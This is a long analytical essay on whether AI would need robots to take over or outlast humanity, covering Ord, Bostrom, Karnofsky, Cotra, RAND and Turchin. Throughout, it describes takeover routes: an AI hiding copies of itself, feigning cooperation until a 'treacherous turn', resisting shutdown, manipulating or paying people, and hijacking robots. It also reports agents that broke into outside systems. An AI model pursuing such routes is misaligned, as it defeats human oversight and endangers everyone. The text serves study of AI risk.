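Joy puts engineered organisms and robots in one class because both could copy themselves, though they would do so in very different ways. A bacterium in warm broth can divide about every twenty minutes, using only the chemicals around it. Each copy contains all the machinery needed to make the next.

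A robot arm can assemble another robot arm from supplied parts, but it can't make the parts itself. To reproduce without human help, robots would also have to operate the mines, refineries, power stations and chip factories needed to produce those parts, so the self-replicating system would be a whole industrial economy.

This undermines Joy's claim about small groups. Someone with the complete blueprints of a robot still couldn't start a robot population in a garage. Growth would also be far slower than an epidemic's and much easier to see, and governments could interrupt it by closing a mine or cutting off chip supplies. Brown and Duguid argued more generally that replication always depends on an environment. They quote the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, who said that artificial self-replicating systems work only "in carefully controlled artificial environments". Modern estimates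 of how soon robots could build robots therefore depend on factories and supply chains.

Parts of Joy's argument hold even if robots never become a species. Software can easily copy itself, so the program controlling one robot could spread to millions already built in factories, as in Turchin and Denkenberger's virus scenario. Small groups may also be able to buy dangerous robots even if they can't breed them. A 2015 open letter, quoted in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us—Revisited*, warned that autonomous weapons need no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials, so every major military power could mass-produce them cheaply.

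Moravec's argument depends on machines that do most work more cheaply than people, competition for scarce resources, and governments that fail to share the proceeds. It does not require robots that breed in the wild, and much of it also applies to machines without bodies. A company whose accountants, lawyers and managers are all software could outbid a family for land as easily as a company full of robots could.

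### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues more generally that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over the work that those institutions now need people to do. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI planning a takeover. Each replacement can look sensible to the company or ministry that makes it. The process resembles the drift into dependence that worried Joy in 2000.

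Moravec relied on voters to tax the robots. Kulveit and colleagues' most important addition is their argument that governments serve citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A government that collected its revenue from automated companies and policed the streets with machines could ignore its citizens more safely. People might keep the right to vote but find that their votes had less and less effect. Moravec's own examples give some reason for concern, since citizens of the Gulf monarchies receive generous benefits but have little power to remove their rulers.

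Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the losses would reinforce one another. If automated companies earn most of a country's income, they can spend some of it on lobbying for lower taxes and on AI-made news and entertainment that presents the existing taxes as harmful. If voters then support tax cuts, the government has less money for pensions and the companies have more for lobbying. Moravec had foreseen the threat to leave and the manipulation of customers, but he treated them as limits on a workable system. Kulveit and colleagues think such pressures could end in an existential catastrophe.

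Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its designers intended. People with faithful and highly capable AI advisers could ask which policies would reduce their influence, then vote and invest accordingly. On this view, the danger comes mainly from misaligned AI, or from a small group of owners who use obedient AI against everyone else.

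Kulveit and colleagues reply that obedient AI does not remove competition. An AI adviser might warn a company's owner that replacing the last human managers would be bad for humanity in the long run, but that the company will go bankrupt if it keeps them while its rivals replace theirs. The owner could avoid this choice only through an agreement that also bound the rivals. Faithful AI advisers might make such agreements easier to negotiate, but countries would still have to enforce them on one another.

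Welfare states offer some evidence against the pessimistic view. They support millions of pensioners who no longer work and who often have considerable political power. But those pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and whose labour the state still needs. Moravec's plan would extend the same protection to a population in which hardly anyone worked.

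## The view that AI is dangerous with or without robot bodies

Moravec's argument about competition applies to software as well as to robots. Many people who worry about AI takeover go further and think a capable, misaligned AI could take control of the world without owning any robots, by using money, computers and people.

### A body as one means among many

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, states this view plainly in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. It holds that a misaligned superhuman intelligence "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection". Even if nobody could build robots, it argues, a very clever and wealthy AI could pay or manipulate people to do its physical work without their realizing it.

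The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar argument in his book *The Precipice*, in a passage reprinted as Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020). He calls it "a major misconception" that an AI would need robots to seize control, and blames Hollywood and the media for spreading it. Without robots, an AI can produce only words, pictures and sounds, but Ord thinks those are exactly what it would need. His examples are Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, who won power by using words to convince millions of people to fight for them, rather than through their own physical strength.

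The comparison is imperfect, because those rulers' followers knew whom they were following and often expected to gain from it. Few people would knowingly help a machine overthrow humanity. Ord's scenario therefore relies on blackmail, propaganda and payment as well as open persuasion.

Ord's reasons for expecting an AI to seek control don't depend on a body either. Developers often train AI by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for some results and penalizes it for others. A system earns no reward while it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable one has a reason to prevent that. It would also benefit from gaining resources and from stopping anyone who tried to change what it was rewarded for. People would interfere if they knew its aims, so it would have a reason to hide them until people could no longer resist. Such a system could be dangerous without hating anyone. Chen (2014),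 in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, describes Bostrom's example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make more paper clips.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats the subject more systematically. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group, he lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over:

- improving its own intelligence;
- planning and overcoming opposition;
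- manipulating people;
- hacking;
- developing new technology;
- making money.

An AI has one of the superpowers Bostrom lists only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined. Physical strength is not one of them. In his scenario, a self-improving AI pretends to be cooperative while it prepares, and acts openly once it is ready.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that much greater intelligence need not bring much greater power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase had taken place before humans appeared, without any such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a person to a person and a mouse, but Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison, since elephants are presumably cleverer than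 mice but don't rule them. One member of the reading group suggested that human power came mostly from knowledge and skills built up over generations. An AI could learn those too, so Davis's point may apply less to a machine that starts with human knowledge.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, argues that AI could be dangerous even without superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagines an enormous number of AIs, each about as capable as a skilled human and able to do roughly what a person can do working remotely from a computer.

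Training a model is a very large one-time expense, but running each copy is comparatively cheap. Karnofsky's estimate depends on this difference. Using figures from a report by Cotra, he calculates that the computing power needed to create the first such AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the American armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the computers they had.

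Karnofsky asks readers to picture skilled people on another planet, about as numerous as the AIs, who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thinks anyone who would worry about those people should also worry about the AIs.

The size of this population is uncertain. Models that reason at length before answering use more computing power, so their owner could run fewer of them at once. Karnofsky also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it. He uses the same assumption to dismiss the hope that rival companies' AIs would keep each other in check. If many AIs stayed loyal to their users or had different goals, their number would matter much less.

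### How an AI could act without its own robots

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that an AI could get people's help by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or just by asking. They make this argument in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. In one of their examples, large numbers of users demanded GPT-4o back when OpenAI withdrew it, though the model had done little to win them over except flatter them. In another, a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. These cases show that people can grow attached to an AI or act on its false statements. But neither model was carrying out a plan, and going to a parade is a much smaller commitment than joining a conspiracy.

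**Through software.** An AI with internet access could do anything that a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. Ord imagines one that hides copies of itself around the world and steals money to pay for help. He points out that human criminals have already done everything in the early part of his scenario, though he said in 2020 that no existing AI could. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organizations' live systems without authorization. Such incidents weaken the assumption that an AI will stay where its developers put it, but they don't show that it could keep control of a system once people had noticed and started to remove it.

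Karnofsky expects companies to give AIs a growing role in high-level decisions because it will be profitable. An AI that managed a company could act through it by hiring staff, renting buildings and signing contracts, and most employees might never need to know what their work was for. It could also appear to be working for the owners while using their servers for its own ends. Karnofsky thinks hostile AIs would need property where nobody could switch them off. Human allies could buy or rent it in their own names, which would make it hard for the authorities to recognize.

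Yudkowsky and Soares think software holds back today's robots more than hardware does. If so, a sufficiently capable AI could make good use of robots that people have already built. It might take them over by hacking or deceiving people, or companies might put it in charge of them. A later attack could reach more robots, as in Turchin and Denkenberger's virus scenario.

Writers who hold this view generally claim that an AI wouldn't need robots to begin a takeover, but many expect robots to play a part later. In Karnofsky's scenario, for example, hostile AIs eventually build factories and military equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might not need robots at all if a few people did laboratory work for it. Other researchers dispute whether AI could keep control for long without machines to replace human labour.

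### Why they think talk of robots misleads

The Future of Life Institute complains about headlines such as "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind", which newspapers often print beside a picture of an armed robot. It argues that such articles make three mistakes by suggesting that the machines to fear are conscious, evil and robotic. A driverless car can run someone over whether or not it has feelings. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in the sense that it steers toward a target, which is the only sense that matters to anyone it threatens. The institute sympathizes with robotics pioneers such as Rodney Brooks, who feel that the tabloids have demonized them. In *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, it notes that science fiction often portrays AI as humanlike robots, although the term covers everything from search algorithms to autonomous weapons.

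The AI that Ord describes would hide its aims and might look like an ordinary, useful program until late in its plan. Films about robots can make the danger seem easier to see, because people would notice a robot army assembling. An AI that acts through software and people also doesn't have to wait for better robots, but people who picture robots may think the danger is distant because they see machines struggle with stairs.

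Ord thinks an AI with thousands of hidden copies would be practically impossible to destroy. Robots, by contrast, look easy to fight, because soldiers can shoot them and their batteries run down. The Future of Life Institute argues that people control tigers by being smarter, so human strength would be little protection against something smarter than people.

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his book, Bostrom worries that people could learn the wrong lesson from real robots. He imagines a period in which driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians because their AI makes mistakes. Engineers build smarter systems, the accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. They then apply this lesson to a much more general AI, which behaves well in every test. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating and pursues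 its own goals, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn".

The AI in this story does not have to care about its own survival. Bostrom suggests that it might let its developers shut it down if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals. It might even break down in a way that reassured them about their next design.

His argument is a good reason not to judge advanced AI by the safety record of cars. It is also difficult to test, because an AI that behaves well could be either trustworthy or waiting for a chance to cause harm. Researchers would need another way to tell the difference, such as examining a model's internal workings or checking how it acts in situations that appear unmonitored.

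Some people who hold this view still use imagery from films. Karnofsky compares the outcome he fears to the *Terminator* films, "minus the time travel and the part where humans win".

### Evidence that AI can get people to act

An AI that acts through people has to influence them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

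The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The best persuader in the group could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Increase in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
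| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved by only 1 point, which could have been chance.

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages made much more difference. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell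 when claims were false. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can say in a short time, which doesn't require a body.

The fourth experiment measured donations of real money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising company, or, in the control group, with an AI about an unrelated subject. The company had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

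These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among people who answered the political questions again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People who took part in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much these people gave.

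Hackenburg and colleagues list several other limits. Participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and the persuaders were strangers to them. A friend might have done better than either the AI or the experts. The stakes were also low, since giving up to £1 to a respected charity is very different from keeping a dangerous secret or breaking the law. The researchers had told the AI what to argue for, so the experiments provide no evidence about whether an AI would try to manipulate people for its own purposes.

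Lasting control would require some people to keep cooperating after others had warned them to stop. One conversation probably wouldn't achieve that, because the effects faded quickly, but nobody yet knows whether regular conversations would sustain them. An AI could also talk to millions of people and work with the few who were willing, or pay people who didn't know what they were helping with.

### The objection that AI has no body

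In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that a body is only one channel through which AI can have influence, alongside software, communication networks, organizations and human operators. They are responding to the common objection that AI can't do much in the physical world because it has no body, and they also point out that some AI does control machines. They accept that a model that only produces text has fewer direct ways to act than one connected to other tools, but people and programs may still act on what it writes.

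Sienicki and Sienicki draw their evidence from two studies published in 2023. In one, a system called ReAct alternated between written reasoning and actions in a set of test environments. In the other, researchers trained a model called Toolformer to send requests to other programs and use the answers. Sienicki and Sienicki say these results do not show that AI can act with unrestricted autonomy or reliably operate critical infrastructure. AI agents have improved a great deal since 2023, but running a power grid is still much harder than using a tool successfully in a test.

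People who hold this view argue that an AI's physical effects depend on what its connections allow it to do. Suppose an AI in a warehouse can only recommend deliveries, which a manager must approve. If the company lets the AI place orders itself, the AI can send a truck across the country without controlling any robots.

Sienicki and Sienicki express this idea as a formula for an AI's effective power:

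P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

Here *c* stands for the AI's cognitive abilities, *a* for its autonomy, *r* for its resources, *d* for the authority people have given it, *k* for how well it is coordinated and connected with other systems, and *η* for the surrounding institutions and safeguards. The formula can't produce a number, because Sienicki and Sienicki don't specify how to measure or combine these factors. But it shows that the objection is too simple, because a robot is only one possible resource, and an AI without one could still have money, permissions and connections. The formula also supports part of Davis's point, since intelligence is only one factor. Sienicki and Sienicki say explicitly that superhuman cognitive performance does not by itself establish existential danger.

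They take a similar position on whether people could switch off a dangerous AI. They consider this a practical and effective safeguard when the model runs on known computers. Shutdown becomes harder when the activity is spread across many organizations, when hospitals or banks depend on the system, or when nobody notices the problem in time. Monitoring and independent backup systems can make it easier. This conclusion is more cautious than Ord's claim that an AI with enough hidden copies would be practically impossible to destroy.

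Showing that AI can act without a body doesn't show that it could cause extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and very different conditions, so some might survive and adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. They don't estimate how likely extinction is. They also consider permanent disempowerment, but if an AI still relied on human workers, people would have at least one way to regain influence, by refusing to work.

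## The view that AI could not outlast humanity without robots

Refusing to work gives people power over an AI only while the AI needs their labour. Ajeya Cotra argues that AI needs that labour now, and that an AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself. Cotra works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. She published the argument in January 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter on the future of AI.

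### Cotra's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. AI runs on chips, which need electricity, buildings and regular repair.
2. People now do essential parts of the work of making, powering and repairing this equipment.
3. If an AI killed or disabled those people before machines could replace their labour, the equipment would fail and the AI would stop running.
4. Therefore, an AI can kill everyone and survive only if it has already become self-sufficient.

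The research group AI Impacts has made a similar case. It estimates that the processors that run AI last five to seven years, and points out that replacing them depends on a few specialized companies spread around the world. The electricity would probably fail much sooner, because people run the power stations.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone that she hopes will be easier to recognize than "artificial general intelligence", which some people think has already arrived. She defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough physical infrastructure that, if every person suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". By "indefinitely" she means until they reach hard physical limits. The AIs would have to run the mines, chip factories and power stations, find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with pollution from their own industry,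 and protect themselves from geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

This definition depends on what machines do, as well as on what AI could do. An AI that could run every power station through robots isn't self-sufficient if people still do the repairs because nobody has bought the robots. If everyone died, it would have to build the robots while its power was failing. Cotra expects this gap between ability and use to be short, because AI companies and their suppliers would have strong commercial reasons to automate.

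Robots alone wouldn't make AI self-sufficient. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, discuss what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Much of the workers' knowledge is tacit, meaning that they learned it through experience and never wrote it down. AI Impacts similarly notes that most people have hands that could do skilled work but still have to learn the skill.

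Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable. She also expects future AI to learn unfamiliar jobs quickly by reading, experimenting and correcting its mistakes. Learning this way would be much easier while experienced workers were still around to prevent expensive mistakes.

Her definition is stricter than the argument requires, because an AI could outlive humanity without growing forever. Suppose people left behind a million suitable chips, and an AI could run on 10,000 of them. If each chip lasted five years in use and the spares kept well in storage, the supply would last 500 years. The AI would still need power and machines to swap the chips, but it would not need a chip factory until the supply ran out. One reader complained that AI Impacts had overlooked partial solutions of this general kind. The reader agreed that an AI would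 need people for some time, but thought the interesting question was how long.

### How many people AI would need

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. She wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how this number changes, because an AI that needed a million people would be in a very different position from one that needed a thousand.

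She also suggests milestones that AI would reach before full self-sufficiency. In one, the AI has all the specialist knowledge and people provide only unskilled labour. They wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

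Lee doubts that a thousand workers would be enough, even with millions of robots, because the remaining jobs would be spread around the world. A robot might do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone would have to be there to do the rest. Other people would have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. He suggests that tens of millions of workers could be needed.

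An AI might not have to force these people to work, since one that secretly controlled a chip company could keep paying its engineers. AI Impacts argues that getting every necessary worker to cooperate would be harder than persuading a small, carefully chosen group. That objection is good while AI needs millions of people, but it weakens as the number falls. Cotra thinks coerced workers or willing defectors would become a serious concern once AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people.

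People could also help AI become independent of them, knowingly or not. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself, including self-repair, energy supply and self-replication. He asked language models to rate how difficult each would be to develop with different amounts of human help. In four of his five trials, the rated difficulty rose as the amount of help fell, and in the fifth the order was reversed. Yamakawa warns against trusting these predictions too much, so they add little to the common-sense view that human help would make the technologies easier to develop.

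Dependence on resources that people control may therefore decline in stages. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) calls this dependence "neither binary nor permanent". It describes how machines in space could make bulky parts from local materials while importing complicated components from Earth, then gradually learn to make those components too.

An AI that needed people could also still kill most of them. If it required 40 million workers, it could kill 99 percent of humanity and still have about twice as many people as it needed. It would have to ensure that the right people survived in the right places, which would be difficult. But Cotra's argument gives no reason to think that an AI would spare anyone whose work it didn't need.

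### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) that his team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong. They asked whether AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether it would try, and they did not count disasters that destroyed civilization but left survivors.

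The team examined nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered. They could not rule out extinction through disease, but one that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population, so an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

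Deliberate heating came closest to disproving the hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team calling it a "true extinction threat", though they were unsure what part AI would play. Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to cause extinction, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

The team identified four things an AI would need:

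- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

They think an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. More robots could make some of the four easier to acquire. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of capable robots could give a hostile or misaligned AI a way to act physically.

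Cotra and Vermeer's team at RAND both think an AI would have to operate without people to maintain it, but for different reasons. Cotra is concerned with whether the AI would survive after everyone had died. Vermeer's team argues that even an AI indifferent to its own survival would have to keep operating while society collapsed, because otherwise it couldn't finish killing the survivors.

The heating scenario may be an exception, because the gases would stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years and could go on doing harm after the AI had stopped. The Sociable does not include working without human maintainers among the minimum requirements for this scenario.

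### An AI that is already in control

RAND's method measures how hard it would be to kill everyone, starting from a world that people still control. Critics who study existential risk reply that an AI would probably take control first, and that this would require far fewer deaths. In May 1940, for example, German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population. The Dutch commander-in-chief decided to surrender the same day. An AI that had gained lasting control could then cause extinction by any method, over any period.

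This reply weakens RAND's conclusion more than Cotra's. An AI that could wait a century could make people build robots, then kill the builders once the robots worked reliably. As Cotra says, it would still have to become self-sufficient before it killed the last person it needed, but the present shortage of capable robots would only delay extinction.

The critics also object that a superintelligent AI might find a method that RAND didn't examine. No list of scenarios could rule that out, but the possibility alone doesn't establish how likely such a method is to work. Vermeer opposes halting AI development over what he calls a highly uncertain catastrophe. He favours AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on powerful greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. These measures would reduce some dangers whether or not AI was involved, but only the safety research would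 address an AI that takes control before it kills anyone.

### From extinction to takeover

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, used the argument about self-sufficiency to make the case for funding robotics research. Its 2026 research note is part of "Blind Spots", a series on areas of AI safety that it thinks need more attention. Coefficient Giving argues that AI can currently do physical harm mainly through people, and that the most dangerous actions require several people to cooperate. A robot army that could maintain itself and reach remote islands would remove the need for their cooperation. Tracking progress in robotics would therefore help researchers judge how close AI is to being able to take over and stay in control.

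Coefficient Giving thinks that robotics researchers produce good technical work but that almost nobody studies what their results imply for self-sufficiency or catastrophic risk. It wants people to investigate when robots could operate at scale without human maintenance, and which bottlenecks might delay automation in industries such as chip-making. It also asks whether people could make AI more dependent on them. It offers funding to people who would take responsibility for the whole subject.

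However, the note overstates Cotra's claim. It cites her as arguing that self-sufficiency is a prerequisite for "any durable AI takeover", but her argument is about extinction. She thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did essential physical work.

History gives some support to her more limited claim. Dictators depend on farmers, engineers and soldiers, but some have kept power for decades because their subjects could not coordinate a revolt. An AI that controlled food supplies and communications might similarly prevent a general strike. Permanent rule of this kind could be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, even if the AI never became self-sufficient.

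People have something to bargain with as long as AI depends on them for physical work. Yamakawa suggests that humanity could use its physical abilities to form a mutually beneficial relationship with AI, and could prolong that relationship by delaying AI's self-sufficiency. He warns that an AI with the goal of surviving might resist the delay.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a similar relationship, in which people help AI systems recover from shocks. AI that relies entirely on this help can't eliminate people without endangering itself. But if AI can recover and grow without people, a fall in the human population can make AI less aligned with human interests, which may reduce the population further. The model illustrates how a bargain could break down, but it doesn't show whether real AI systems would develop this way.

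Robotics is therefore a better indicator of whether AI could survive human extinction than of whether it could seize power. A funder who watched only robots might miss an AI gaining control through software and human employees. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that much less than a robot army could be catastrophic, such as robots that could attack world leaders or run biological laboratories by themselves.

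### An AI that makes a mistake or doesn't need to survive

An AI might kill everyone before it was ready to replace them. It could overestimate its ability to run a chip factory because it had read every manual but never done the work. AI Impacts argues that a careful AI would test its skills first, and that people would find it easier to detect an AI making chips than one lying about its goals. Cotra likewise thinks people could watch for a misaligned AI trying to become more self-sufficient. But if companies automate their factories to save money, an AI could gain the necessary experience openly, as part of what looks like ordinary business.

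An AI might also accept a large risk if its alternatives were worse. Suppose it expects its developers to shut it down tomorrow and believes it has a 5 percent chance of surviving without people. If it cares only about its own survival, killing everyone offers better odds than waiting. Turchin and Denkenberger's young AI could face a choice like this.

Other AIs might not care whether they survived. AI Impacts answers that survival is useful for almost any long-term goal, and that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power or kill everyone. Survival does help with many goals, but some would be achieved once everyone was dead. An obedient AI could also carry out the orders of a person who wanted to end the human race. AI Impacts concedes that murder-suicide happens among humans and is worth considering for AI too.

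Cotra's argument cannot rule out human extinction caused by an AI that is mistaken or suicidal. An AI that killed everyone too early would lose its own future, but that gives it a reason to wait only if it understands the danger and wants that future. RAND's requirement applies to more of these cases, because such an AI would usually still have to operate long enough to find the last survivors.

### Microscopic machines and Turchin's case for robots

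Cotra allows that machines unlike today's robots could replace human labour. Highly advanced AI might eventually run on microscopic machines similar to bacteria, which could copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. An AI in a data centre could develop them by directing people and robots in a laboratory. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find an alternative to conventional robots, but he thinks the alternative might require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

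Whether these machines would be an exception to the need for robots depends partly on what counts as a robot. Bostrom, for example, called his bacterium-sized replicator a robot. The difference matters more in practice, because researchers who tracked factory robots and humanoids would get little warning if an AI developed a microscopic substitute.

Alexey Turchin, who compiled the grid of AI dangers with Denkenberger, argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that an AI would need independent robotic infrastructure to rule a world without people. Without robots, he thinks, it could still kill everyone and itself, or rule by enslaving people.

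According to Turchin, discussions of this subject, including Yudkowsky's, so often involve nanotechnology because an AI might be able to build microscopic machines secretly and within weeks, then use them to kill everyone at once. If it could also run its computations on these machines, it would no longer depend on data centres that people could bomb or disconnect. Engineered organisms might do some of the physical work, but Turchin doesn't think an AI could move its computations into them, so it would still need chips.

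Many people doubt that either superintelligence or nanotechnology is possible, and find a scenario that requires both even less likely. Turchin therefore imagines a world with neither. In his scenario, an AI first gains power in one country and governs through human puppets. It then builds robots that can build more robots, including humanoids to operate machinery designed for people. Finally, it attacks the rest of the world with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones.

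This plan avoids speculative technology but is much easier to stop. Conventional factories are visible, and other countries could attack them before the AI was ready. Turchin says the robotic infrastructure would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, and admits that hiding it could be difficult. Rival AIs might also take over other countries in the meantime. He considers chip factories the main obstacle and suggests that construction might take around a year, but gives no calculation for this.

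## How soon robots could do most physical work

Turchin's guess that an AI could build its robotic infrastructure in about a year is among the shortest forecasts. Others expect this to take decades. Forecasters disagree about whether today's robots mainly lack good control or good hands, how quickly factories could build better robots, and whether anyone would buy them.

### Cotra's and Lee's forecasts

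In their 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee each forecast when AI would become self-sufficient, which it would need to be to outlast humanity. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee sees a less than 10 percent chance of it happening within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. On either view, robots that do most physical work should come sooner, because they are easier to achieve than machines that need no people at all.

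Cotra expects companies to automate physical work alongside office work, and she expects AI to become much more intelligent. Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. She leans towards thinking the problem is their software rather than their hardware, as she thinks it was with self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could quickly make many existing machines useful.

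Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too. The human hand has many touch sensors and can apply the right force to pick something up without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Once someone builds a robot with all the abilities of a person, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are affordable and easy to repair.

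Lee's favourite example is Starship, a company whose robots deliver lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. He visited them six years before the debate and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough, and he suspects that repairs, human support and thin profit margins held the business back. The example shows that a working robot doesn't guarantee rapid growth, but it is weaker evidence about a robot that could do any manual job, because far more customers would want one.

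They also disagree about how much companies would gain by automating chip factories, where workers' unwritten knowledge is especially important. Lee suspects that machines already do most of the routine tasks and that the remaining workers are there to fix problems. He thinks replacing them would save some wages but might not make a factory much faster. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more factories, because AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes their chips. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he thinks the shortage may be of expertise rather than manual labor.

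### Whether robots can learn to use their hands

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks makes the best-known argument that dexterity will take a long time. Companies such as Tesla and Figure hope to train humanoids on videos of people doing manual tasks, much as other companies trained language models on text. Brooks thinks they are collecting the wrong data, because a video shows how a hand moves but leaves out most of what it feels.

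He points out that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers had found good ways to record them. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs in order to understand speech. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

Brooks cites research estimating that the hairless skin of each human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. He also describes a demonstration from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He has decades of experience building robots, but his company makes wheeled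 warehouse robots and has had to persuade investors who preferred humanoids.

Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, reports one reply to Brooks. A camera on a self-driving car can't do everything a human eye does, but engineers can add radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They might similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared sensors in a robot's hand.

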